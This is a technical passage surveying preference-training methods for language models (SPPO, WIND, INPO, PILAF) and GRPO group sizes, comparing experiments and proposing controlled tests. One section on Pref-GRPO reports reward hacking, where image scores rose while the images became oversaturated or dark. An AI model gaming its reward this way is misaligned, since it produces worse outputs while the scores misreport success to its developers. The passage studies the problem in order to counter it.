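PILAF achieves the best objective value in both settings. In the iterative one, it matched the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. If that means 40% fewer prompts, PILAF saves 40% of the labels but only 10% of the generation compute compared with plain sampling, because it needs three forward passes where plain sampling needs two (0.6 · 3 = 1.8). PILAF is therefore most attractive when labels are expensive.

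The comparison with the best and worst of eight does not show whether PILAF would beat selection by a judge. Feng and colleagues limited the judge to two responses per prompt, so this baseline chose its pair by the policy's own log-ratios. SPPO and INPO use the judge to choose the pair, which adds information that the policy lacks. The experiments also used the same reward model to label the pairs and to evaluate the results, and the preferences followed Bradley-Terry by design.

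## Experiments that compare the two schemes

A direct test would train the same model twice, once with two responses per prompt and once with many, and change nothing else. None of the 2024 papers that introduced SPPO, WIND and INPO reports such a test, but each has an experiment that answers part of the question.

### SPPO with fewer opponents in the estimate

Wu and colleagues trained the Mistral model for three rounds with K = 2 in the win-rate estimate and compared it with their usual K = 5. They scored both versions against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

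| Round | Length-corrected win rate, K = 2 | Length-corrected win rate, K = 5 | Raw win rate, K = 2 | Raw win rate, K = 5 | Characters per answer, K = 2 | Characters per answer, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85% | 24.79% | 23.53% | 23.51% | 1,948 | 1,855 |
| 2 | 26.91% | 26.89% | 27.24% | 27.62% | 1,999 | 2,019 |
| 3 | 28.26% | 28.53% | 28.22% | 31.02% | 1,961 | 2,163 |

The two versions' length-corrected win rates never differ by more than a point. The K = 5 version ends with a raw win rate 2.8 points higher, but its answers are 10% longer, and the judge tends to favour long answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimate.

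With 805 instructions, a win rate near 28% has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. If the two versions' errors were independent, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The true figure is probably somewhat smaller because both versions answered the same instructions. The final raw difference of 2.8 points could therefore be chance, and the experiment could easily miss a real effect of a point or two in either direction.

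Both versions still trained on the best and worst of five responses, so the result suggests that a precise target adds little once the training pair is well chosen. It does not suggest that two random responses would be enough.

The self-comparison also made the targets smaller with K = 2. A response certain to win has an estimate of 0.75 instead of 0.9, so its target is 250 instead of 400. Wu and colleagues name K = 3 as a third setting but leave it out of their table, so there is no intermediate result to show a trend.

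Extra opponents reduce noise and also show which member of the pair is unusual. Suppose one of five responses is certain to beat the other four, which are equally good. With K = 5, the winner's estimate is 0.9 and the loser's is 0.4, so training pushes the winner up four times as hard as it pushes the loser down. With K = 2, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.25, so training pushes both equally hard, even though the loser is as good as the other three responses. The similar scores suggest that this distinction matters little in practice, at least on this benchmark.

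The K = 2 results also help explain SPPO's lead over IPO. Wu and colleagues ran iterative IPO on pairs selected in the same way, and its length-corrected win rate fell from 23.78% in the first round to 20.06% in the third. SPPO with K = 2 finished eight points higher, although its targets also used only one comparison between the winner and the loser, so averaging over several opponents can't be the main reason for SPPO's lead. The loss, the soft labels or the tuning could have contributed. Length probably did too, since the final IPO model's answers averaged 2,760 characters. PairRM ranked the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to PairRM's bias towards long answers.

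### WIND against SPPO and J-BOND

Yang and colleagues changed both the sampling and the objective but otherwise followed SPPO's setup for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same prompts, judge (PairRM), learning rate and batch size. They also trained a variant of J-BOND. The table shows the results after three rounds, except for the first row, which gives Wu and colleagues' scores for the starting model. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose the right ending for a sentence, and MMLU tests general knowledge. MT-Bench scores are GPT-4's ratings, out of 10, of answers to 80 two-turn questions.

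| Model | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.89 | 78.73 | 65.59 | – |
| SPPO | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

WIND has the best score on three of the four benchmarks, but the differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so WIND's lead of 2.3 points over SPPO has a standard error of about 1.7. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so SPPO's lead of 1.6 points has a standard error of about 0.6. The difference least likely to be due to chance therefore favours SPPO. Yang and colleagues write that both baselines got worse over the rounds while WIND kept improving, but SPPO's HellaSwag score rose in every round, from 79.80 to 80.86.

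The source of the SPPO scores is also somewhat uncertain. Yang and colleagues say they reproduced SPPO on different hardware, but all nine of their SPPO scores on GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU match those that Wu and colleagues published, to two decimal places. A new training run would almost certainly have changed some of them, so the scores probably come from the original paper or the released models. They would still be a fair baseline if Yang and colleagues evaluated WIND in exactly the same way.

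Small changes in evaluation can reverse the ranking of SPPO and WIND. The released SPPO model scored 74.91% on GSM8K in Wu and colleagues' evaluation, below WIND's 77.18%, but it scored 78.2% in Chen and colleagues' evaluation, which counted only answers in the required format. SPPO lowered the starting model's score by about one point in the first evaluation and raised it by almost two in the second.

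MT-Bench scores are similarly unstable. Yang and colleagues give the third-round SPPO model 8.05 for the first turn and 7.76 for the second, while Chen and colleagues give it 8.36 and 7.49. The averages are almost the same, but each turn's score differs by about 0.3, as much as WIND's overall lead over SPPO. The average is steadier than either turn's score, so WIND's lead may be real, but 80 questions are too few to be confident of it.

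A more basic problem is that most of these benchmarks don't measure what the methods optimise. GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU have fixed correct answers, so they mainly test whether preference training has damaged other abilities. Only MT-Bench uses a judge, which scores each answer alone. Yang and colleagues report no AlpacaEval results and no direct comparison between WIND's answers and SPPO's. If WIND drew only two responses per prompt, it also could not select an extreme pair. Xiao and colleagues found that selecting such a pair added 13 points on AlpacaEval for the same starting model, so any loss from using two responses would be most likely to appear on a win-rate benchmark.

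WIND also has a reference-model penalty, and Yang and colleagues did not run SPPO with one or WIND without one. Even a large and reliable lead for WIND over SPPO could therefore come from the penalty instead of the sampling. The comparison with J-BOND doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses either, because J-BOND has a different objective and draws some of its responses from an anchor policy.

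### How much time two responses save

The evidence that WIND is faster is stronger than the evidence that it produces better models. Yang and colleagues chart the methods' running times in seconds but don't state the values in their discussion. They conclude that WIND is much more efficient at generating data, as one would expect if it draws fewer responses and makes fewer comparisons.

Chen and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of the possible saving. On eight H100 GPUs, one round of SPPO with the Llama model took about 66 minutes:

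- Generating and comparing responses took about 49 minutes.
- Building the training pairs took about 90 seconds.
- Training the policy took about 16 minutes.

If generation and comparison took time in proportion to the number of responses, drawing two responses instead of five would cut their combined time from 49 minutes to about 20. The whole round would then take about 37 minutes, 44% less. The reduction would be larger if comparisons take up much of the 49 minutes, since their number falls by a factor of ten, and smaller if part of that time is fixed, such as the time to load models.

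The saved time could also be used for more prompts. But Yang and colleagues used 20,000 prompts in each round, as SPPO did, so their experiment tests whether WIND can do as well as SPPO with less data, not whether spreading the same number of responses over more prompts gives a better model.

### INPO against SPPO

The published AlpacaEval results for INPO and SPPO are not comparable, because the two papers used different prompts and starting models. Zhang and colleagues report a length-corrected win rate of 42.6% for INPO, and Wu and colleagues report 28.5% and 38.8% for SPPO. Zhang and colleagues started from a Llama-3-8B base model that had learned to follow instructions by imitation only. Their judge was a preference model with 8 billion parameters, about 20 times as large as PairRM.

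They therefore ran SPPO and iterative DPO themselves, and repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions. For the base model, all three methods used the 8-billion-parameter preference model.

| Method | AlpacaEval, from base model | Arena-Hard, from base model | AlpacaEval, from Instruct | Arena-Hard, from Instruct |
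|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 16.0% | 10.2% | 24.8% | 21.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% | 41.8% | 42.5% |

INPO scores higher than SPPO in every column. When training starts from the base model, INPO leads by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval, about four standard errors, so sampling error in the benchmark is unlikely to explain the gap. When training starts from the Instruct model, the lead is only 2.6 points, about one standard error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Instruct model had less room to improve because it had already gone through RLHF.

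INPO selected its pairs from eight responses, so the result does not show that two responses are enough. It is relevant to whether training needs a win-rate estimate after the pair is selected, because INPO's target records only which response won, yet INPO outperformed a method that averages each response's results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that avoiding errors in the estimated win rates may have helped. Wu and colleagues' K = 2 test makes that explanation less convincing, since a much noisier estimate hardly changed SPPO's score.

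Tuning is at least as plausible an explanation. Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO, equivalent to η = 10, 100, 133, 200 and 500, and chose 200. For SPPO they followed the official code, and they do not describe a similar search. Step size can matter a lot, since INPO collapsed at large step sizes in the ENPO experiments. A step size that suits SPPO on one model with PairRM may also be a poor choice for another model with a larger judge.

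INPO and iterative DPO both need to know only which response in a pair won, not an estimated win rate. Zhang and colleagues took both their DPO baseline and their selection of the best and worst of eight responses from the same published workflow. Starting from the base model, INPO still finished 14 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval. The loss and its settings can have an effect this large, so they could also account for the smaller gap between INPO and SPPO.

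On benchmarks with fixed answers, INPO and SPPO scored nearly the same. Their averages over six such tests were 60.0 and 59.5 when trained from the base model, and 57.9 and 57.5 when trained from the Instruct model. On GSM8K, INPO scored two points higher than SPPO when trained from the Instruct model, much as WIND did, but INPO and SPPO were nearly tied when trained from the base model (80.8 against 80.9).

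### What later reruns add

Studies from 2025 and 2026 reran or re-evaluated SPPO and INPO while changing other parts of training. They show how much those other parts matter, but they don't compare using two responses with using many. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates, with Wu and colleagues' K = 2 test in the first row for comparison.

| What changed | Model | Before | After |
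|---|---|---|---|
| K in SPPO's estimate, from 2 to 5 | Mistral | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| Reference-model penalty added to SPPO | Mistral | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| Reference-model penalty added to SPPO | Llama Instruct | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Reference-model penalty added to SPPO | Gemma | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| Reference-model penalty added to INPO | Llama base | 41.6% | 42.6% |
| SPPO's targets corrected for similar responses | Llama Instruct | 44.8% | 46.2% |
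| INPO's training judge, from a reward model to a preference model | Llama base | 37.6% | 42.6% |
| INPO's step size, from 1,067 to 133 | Llama Instruct | 26.8% | 45.8% |
| AlpacaEval's judge, from an older to a newer configuration | Llama trained with S-SPPO | 41.0% | 47.5% |

The three results for adding a penalty to SPPO come from Tang and colleagues, who kept SPPO's sampling. Adding a penalty alone improved SPPO by between 1.3 and 6.9 points, which makes WIND's penalty a serious confounder. The largest gain does not directly estimate the effect of WIND's penalty, because it came from penalising the KL divergence in both directions and WIND penalises it in only one. Tang and colleagues found that the direction WIND uses mainly raised the raw win rate, while the other direction made responses shorter.

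The last row shows that scores from different papers may not be comparable. Chen and colleagues scored the same S-SPPO model with two versions of the AlpacaEval judge, and its score was 6.5 points higher with the newer one. S-SPPO's 47.5% comes from the newer judge, so it should be compared with SPPO's 44.8% under that judge, not with the 38.8% that Wu and colleagues published. S-SPPO therefore leads SPPO by 2.7 points. Correcting the targets alone accounts for 1.4 of those points, and the rest comes from adding the component that pushes the model's internal representations apart.

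Rerunning the same method gives another measure of noise. Tang and colleagues' run of SPPO with K = 5 on Mistral scored 26.4% after the first round and 29.2% after the third, while Wu and colleagues' own run scored 24.8% and 28.5%. In both rounds, these two runs differ by more than Wu and colleagues' results for K = 2 and K = 5 differ from each other.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

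Drawing more responses can help by giving a better choice of training pair and by making the targets more precise. To separate these effects, an experiment needs four versions of training with the same starting model, prompts, judge, loss, penalty and number of updates. The table shows what each version would need per prompt.

| Training pair | Target uses only the comparison within the pair | Target uses all the other responses |
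|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 2 responses, 1 comparison | 5 responses, 7 comparisons |
| Best and worst of five | 5 responses, 10 comparisons | 5 responses, 10 comparisons |

Wu and colleagues tested only the bottom row, and they did not keep the size of the targets fixed. Testing the top row would show whether extra opponents help when the pair has not been selected, which is the question that follows from WIND's argument about noisy labels. Testing the left column would show how much selection helps when the targets are equally crude with and without it.

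A second experiment would fix the total number of responses at 100,000 instead of fixing the number of prompts. It would train on every response and compare 50,000 prompts with two responses each against 20,000 prompts with five each. A third version, with five responses to each of 5,000 prompts, would have as many pairwise comparisons as the version with two responses per prompt.

A regression on differences in estimated win rates, over all pairs of the K responses, is convenient for the fixed-budget experiment because η then has the same meaning for every K. The researchers should still tune η separately for each version, because noisier labels may require smaller steps. They should also include a value of η small enough for the model to reach its targets, or the experiment would be a poor test of how accurately a regression recovers win rates.

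The experiments also need to vary the type of label. If using five responses beats using two by a wide margin with hard labels but not with soft ones, that would be good evidence that the advantage comes from reducing noise.

AlpacaEval alone is too small to measure the outcome. If errors are independent, its 805 instructions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about six points. Directly comparing the trained models' answers on new prompts would be more informative, but it would take about 20,000 comparisons to have the same chance of distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50%. The final judge should differ from the one used in training, and the researchers should report answer lengths. Each version also needs several independent training runs, because more test prompts do not reduce the variation between runs.

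A smaller version of the experiment could measure the errors directly. Yang and colleagues ran one test with 20 artificial prompts and 100 possible responses to each, few enough to compute every win rate and the equilibrium exactly. They used the exact win rates, so they did not test sampling. Drawing two or five responses in the same setting would show how quickly each scheme approaches the known equilibrium. This smaller experiment could not replace the one with a language model, because it gives every response a separate probability and so leaves out the generalisation between prompts that the regression depends on.

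The full experiment would be practical to run. At Chen and colleagues' 66 minutes per round, training the four versions in the table five times each, with three rounds per run, would take at most about 66 hours on eight H100 GPUs, not counting tuning and evaluation.

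## Win rates as rewards in group-based reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt. Researchers use it mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and they have tested a wide range of group sizes. GRPO can also use win rates as rewards, so these tests are relevant to how many responses a preference method should sample per prompt.

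### The GRPO update

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and GRPO replaces that network with the average reward of a group of responses.

1. The current policy generates K responses to a prompt.
2. A reward function scores each response. In mathematics the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.
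3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
4. Training raises or lowers the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy, and some versions add a KL penalty.

If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three each have −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

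### Replacing the score with a win rate

Group-based reinforcement learning can train on preferences by setting each response's reward wᵢ to the share of comparisons it wins against the rest of its group. SPPO uses the same estimate but also compares each response with itself. These rewards always average 1/2 within a group, so GRPO's advantage is wᵢ − 1/2 before it divides by the group's standard deviation. SPPO approximates the same policy gradient at its usual step size, and SPO uses the same kind of reward for control tasks.

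*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one response's reward depends on the others in its group, GRPO trains the model to produce responses that beat the others in a zero-sum game. This is the intended game when the rewards are win rates, but the average reward stays at 1/2 however much the model improves, so researchers need an outside opponent to measure progress.

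The theory also shows that the group size K affects the weight of a win rate when it is added to an ordinary score, such as a length penalty. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each response's score. For an ordinary score, that mean includes the response's own score, so the subtraction multiplies the score's average effect by (K−1)/K. Win rates avoid this shrinkage because their group mean is constant. The win rate therefore counts K/(K−1) times as much as intended relative to the ordinary score, or 2 times with two responses and 1.14 times with eight.

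GRPO handles a bonus for differing from the rest of the group much less well than it handles a win rate. It gives a pairwise diversity bonus only (K−2)/(2(K−1)) of its proper weight, which is 3/7 for eight responses and zero for two, even though two can be enough for a win rate. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions, using two responses per question. GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while their corrected estimator lowered it to 0.08. This matters for open-ended writing, where *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) aims for responses that are both preferred and diverse.

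### Dividing by the spread

With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, so the advantages depend only on which response has the higher reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO with groups of two therefore has the same preference objective as Nash learning from human feedback, up to constants, even when the rewards come from a scoring model.

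Dividing by the standard deviation is harmless with random hard labels, because it only doubles every advantage, but with soft labels it can reverse the direction of training. A response with a 0.51 chance of winning gets the same advantage as one with a 0.99 chance, as if the judge always picked the more likely winner. In the three-response example, GRPO with pairs, soft labels and division would therefore favour C over both A and B, although C has the lowest true win rate. Some versions of GRPO already leave out the division, which fixes this problem.

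In larger groups, dividing rewards by their standard deviation removes information about the judge's certainty. If eight responses have a strict order, their win rates run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.33. If they are equally good and each label is a coin flip, the standard deviation is typically about 0.19. The random group therefore updates the model a little over half as strongly as the ordered group without division, but equally strongly with it.

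### A pairwise judge in practice

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies win-rate rewards to image generation. For each of 5,000 prompts, the model FLUX.1-dev generates eight images, a pairwise judge compares every pair, and each image's share of wins becomes its reward. This takes 28 comparisons per prompt, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, whereas a model that scores images individually needs eight queries.

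The researchers wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which scores rise while the images get worse. Training on the scoring model HPSv2 produced oversaturated images, and training on another, UnifiedReward, produced unnaturally dark ones. The table shows results on their own 600-prompt benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as evaluator.

| Training reward | Overall | Logical reasoning | Text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
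| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 28.2 | 31.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.8 | 31.0 | 33.1 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 32.1 | 34.4 |
| Pairwise win rate | 69.5 | 44.1 | 47.1 |

The win-rate reward also did best on three image-quality measures that no method had trained on. On an outside benchmark, T2I-CompBench, its lead over UnifiedReward was smaller (51.9 to 50.2).

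Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to a reduction in what they call illusory advantage. Scoring models give similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. Win rates are more spread out, so the division magnifies them less. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Eight scores spaced 0.001 apart give the same advantages as eight win rates spaced evenly from 0 to 1 in the same order.

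Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. The best of eight strictly ordered images has an advantage of 1.53 under win rates, whereas an image that scores far above seven similar ones can have an advantage of up to 2.65 under raw scores. But the methods compared in the table also use different judges, a pairwise model for win rates and scoring models for raw scores, so a better judge could account for much of the improvement.

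### Making fewer comparisons per group

The mean reward in a group can stay at 1/2 without comparing every pair of responses. For example, if eight responses are arranged in a ring and each is compared only with its two neighbours, eight comparisons are needed. The table compares this design with others, using values calculated from the definitions.

| Design for eight responses | Comparisons | Opponents per response | Mean reward | What the reward estimates |
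|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | 7 | 1/2 | Win rate |
| Ring | 8 | 2 | 1/2 | Win rate |
| Four separate pairs | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | Win rate |
| One shared opponent, newly drawn from the policy | 8 | 1 | Varies | Win rate |
| Knockout, counting rounds won | 7 | 1 to 3 | 7/8 | A mixture of powers of the win rate |

The ring and the separate pairs give noisier rewards, but each comparison still contributes equally to the estimates for two responses. A shared opponent requires a ninth response. The opponent's strength affects all the group's rewards in a similar way, so subtracting the group mean removes much of this effect. But if the opponent is so weak that every response beats it, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

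Keeping one opponent throughout training, such as an answer from the starting model, would remove the need to generate new ones. But it would also change the objective to beating that opponent, and the policy that Munos and colleagues trained this way did badly against an RLHF baseline.

A knockout uses few comparisons, but its reward is not the win rate. If the judge follows a strict order and F is the probability that a response beats a random opponent, the expected number of rounds it wins is F + F³ + F⁷. The later terms are large only for very good responses. A response needs F of about 0.61 to reach the average of 7/8 of a round, so training pushes down responses that are slightly better than the median. This reward may suit someone who wants best-of-N behaviour, but it does not give the exponential update in p(y).

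### Two responses against sixteen

The most direct test of small groups comes from Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) in *It Takes Two*. They trained three models on mathematics problems, with rewards based only on whether each answer was correct, using either two or sixteen responses per prompt. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer, averaged here over their five benchmarks. Each benchmark figure is an average over 32 attempts.

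| Model and training problems | Before training | K = 2 | K = 16 | Hours, K = 2 | Hours, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DS 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO subset | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 | 17.7 |

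Training with groups of two used 0.15 million responses, compared with 1.2 million for groups of sixteen, and took 21% of the time. Wu, Ma and colleagues report that groups of two reached 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen, but that figure includes what the models could do before training. Groups of two improved single-answer accuracy by about 94% as much as groups of sixteen did.

The larger groups used eight times as many responses in total and gained about one percentage point more. This shows steeply diminishing returns from extra responses to the same prompts. It does not show which group size is better for a fixed number of responses, because the totals differed. A longer run on MATH comes closer to an equal-budget comparison. In that run, groups of two reached higher validation scores than groups of sixteen in less time, with new responses drawn whenever both responses in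 a pair had the same outcome.

Their explanation resembles the argument for WIND. Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem. A correct answer in a pair has an advantage of 1 if its partner is wrong and 0 if its partner is also correct, so its average advantage is 1 − p. A wrong answer's average advantage is −p. Each pair gives a crude estimate of how surprising an answer is, and training averages these estimates over many updates.

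The average advantage in a large group has an extra factor of 1/√(p(1−p)) from dividing by the standard deviation. This factor is 2 for a problem that the model solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves 1% of the time. Large groups therefore place relatively more weight on very hard and very easy problems, and the test does not separate this effect from the effect of estimating the mean more precisely.

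### Tests that let the number of responses grow

Most other tests also keep the number of prompts or updates fixed, so larger groups require more responses. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) tested its own method on search tasks with the same number of updates for each group size. Accuracy was 24.8% with one response per prompt, 32.4% with four, 34.2% with eight and 34.9% with sixteen. Quadrupling the responses from four to sixteen added 2.5 points.

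Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, tried groups of 8 to 128 responses when training models to detect posts that break a platform's rules. They report that performance rises smoothly with more responses before levelling off. Their rewards combine correctness with a language model's assessment of the reasoning, so they are somewhat closer to preference judgments than the rewards used for mathematics are.

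In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 responses per prompt when training 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics. The models learned most per unique prompt with groups of 32, but the best group size depended on the compute available, since larger groups leave less compute for other prompts.

Tan and colleagues also found that, with total training held fixed, they could repeat a smaller set of problems up to 25 times without doing significantly worse, although 100 repetitions caused overfitting. When prompts are scarce, returning to a prompt later with a small group could therefore provide some of the benefit of a large group, and the new responses would come from an improved policy.

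### Tests that count total responses

In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO, using groups of 64 or 16 responses per prompt. Accuracy peaked at 47.3% with groups of 64, after 1.56 million responses, or about 24,000 prompts. With groups of 16, it peaked at 47.1% after 0.63 million responses, or about 39,000 prompts. The larger groups therefore needed roughly 40% fewer prompts but 2.5 times as many responses to reach almost the same accuracy.

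Small groups did not always match the performance of larger ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, performance peaked at 44.0% with groups of 128 and 41.3% with groups of 16. The larger groups used about eight times as many responses on nearly the same number of prompts, so this comparison doesn't test whether the smaller groups would have done as well with more prompts.

*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compared group sizes from 8 to 128 on classical control tasks. Groups of eight generally learned fastest for a given amount of simulated experience. Part of this advantage comes from smaller groups allowing more frequent updates, but the pattern largely remained when the researchers measured learning per update instead. Because these tasks do not involve language models, the results are weak evidence about the best group size for training them.

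### What changes when the reward is a win rate

A small group often contains only correct or only wrong answers. The table gives the share of groups that contain both, assuming the answers are independent.

| Chance of a correct answer | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

*Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probabilities to calculate how many extra responses are needed when one-sided groups are discarded. When the chance of success is 10%, groups of eight need about 1.76 times as many responses as they would if every group were useful, and groups of four need 2.91 times as many. For robot training, the paper adds a small continuous score for execution quality, and these scores almost never tie. This method reached target success rates with up to 56% fewer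 attempts.

These figures make small groups look worse than they are. At a 10% success rate, both answers are correct or both are wrong in 82% of pairs, so training ignores those pairs. But 90% of correct answers are paired with a wrong one, so training still uses most of the rare successes. This helps explain why groups of two responses could perform nearly as well as groups of sixteen.

Hard preference labels avoid ties because the judge must choose a winner in every pair, so preference training wastes fewer pairs than training with a correct-or-incorrect reward. But the judge must also choose when two responses are equally good, or when both are wrong solutions to a mathematics problem. A correct-or-incorrect reward would give such pairs no weight, while a hard preference label adds noise.

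Group size also affects noise differently for correctness rewards than for win rates. A correctness reward is exact for each response, so a larger group only improves the estimate of the mean that GRPO subtracts. If the reward has variance σ², subtracting the average reward of the other responses in a group of K gives an advantage with variance σ² · K/(K−1). The variance is 2σ² for pairs and 1.07σ² for groups of sixteen, so pairs need at most about 1.9 times as many responses to make up for the extra noise.

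With win rates, the mean reward is already known, and a larger group reduces the noise in each reward. For hard labels close to coin flips, increasing the group from two responses to sixteen lowers the variance of each reward from 0.25 to 0.017, but requires 15 times as many comparisons per response. Tests with correctness rewards could therefore understate the value of large groups when the judge takes little compute and gives hard labels. Accurate soft labels leave much less noise for extra opponents to remove, so they are closer to correctness rewards in this respect.

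### Giving some prompts more responses than others

Prompts differ in how much a larger group helps. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model needed at least eight attempts to solve more than 28% of the MATH training problems. Their method fixes the total number of responses and chooses which problem to try next after each one. With sixteen responses for four problems, it might stop after two on a problem that has already produced one correct and one incorrect response, and use seven on a harder problem. They report consistent improvements over equal-sized groups for several models and datasets.

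Kim and colleagues use a simpler rule called Pilot-Commit. In a pilot stage, it draws a few responses to three times as many prompts as it needs. It keeps the prompts with a success rate between 12.5% and 75%, then draws the remaining responses only for those. To reach the target accuracy, ordinary GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit with groups of 64 or 128, and 1 to 1.4 times as many with groups of 16. The pilot doubles the number of responses generated per update for groups of 16 and increases it by 50% for the larger groups.

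*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) also adapts the number of responses, because one-sided groups waste computation and shrink the batch's gradient. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that the early stages of training produce a disproportionate share of the accuracy gains, which is a reason to vary the allocation over time as well.

A win-rate version would need a different test for useful prompts. With hard labels, one comparison always produces one winner and one loser, so the spread of rewards in a pair is the same whether or not the responses differ in quality. A pilot group of eight responses could be used to test whether win rates vary more than they would if each comparison were a coin flip, but comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons. With a calibrated judge, one soft label for two responses gives some indication, since a probability near 0.5 suggests that the model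 would learn little from further comparisons between similar responses.
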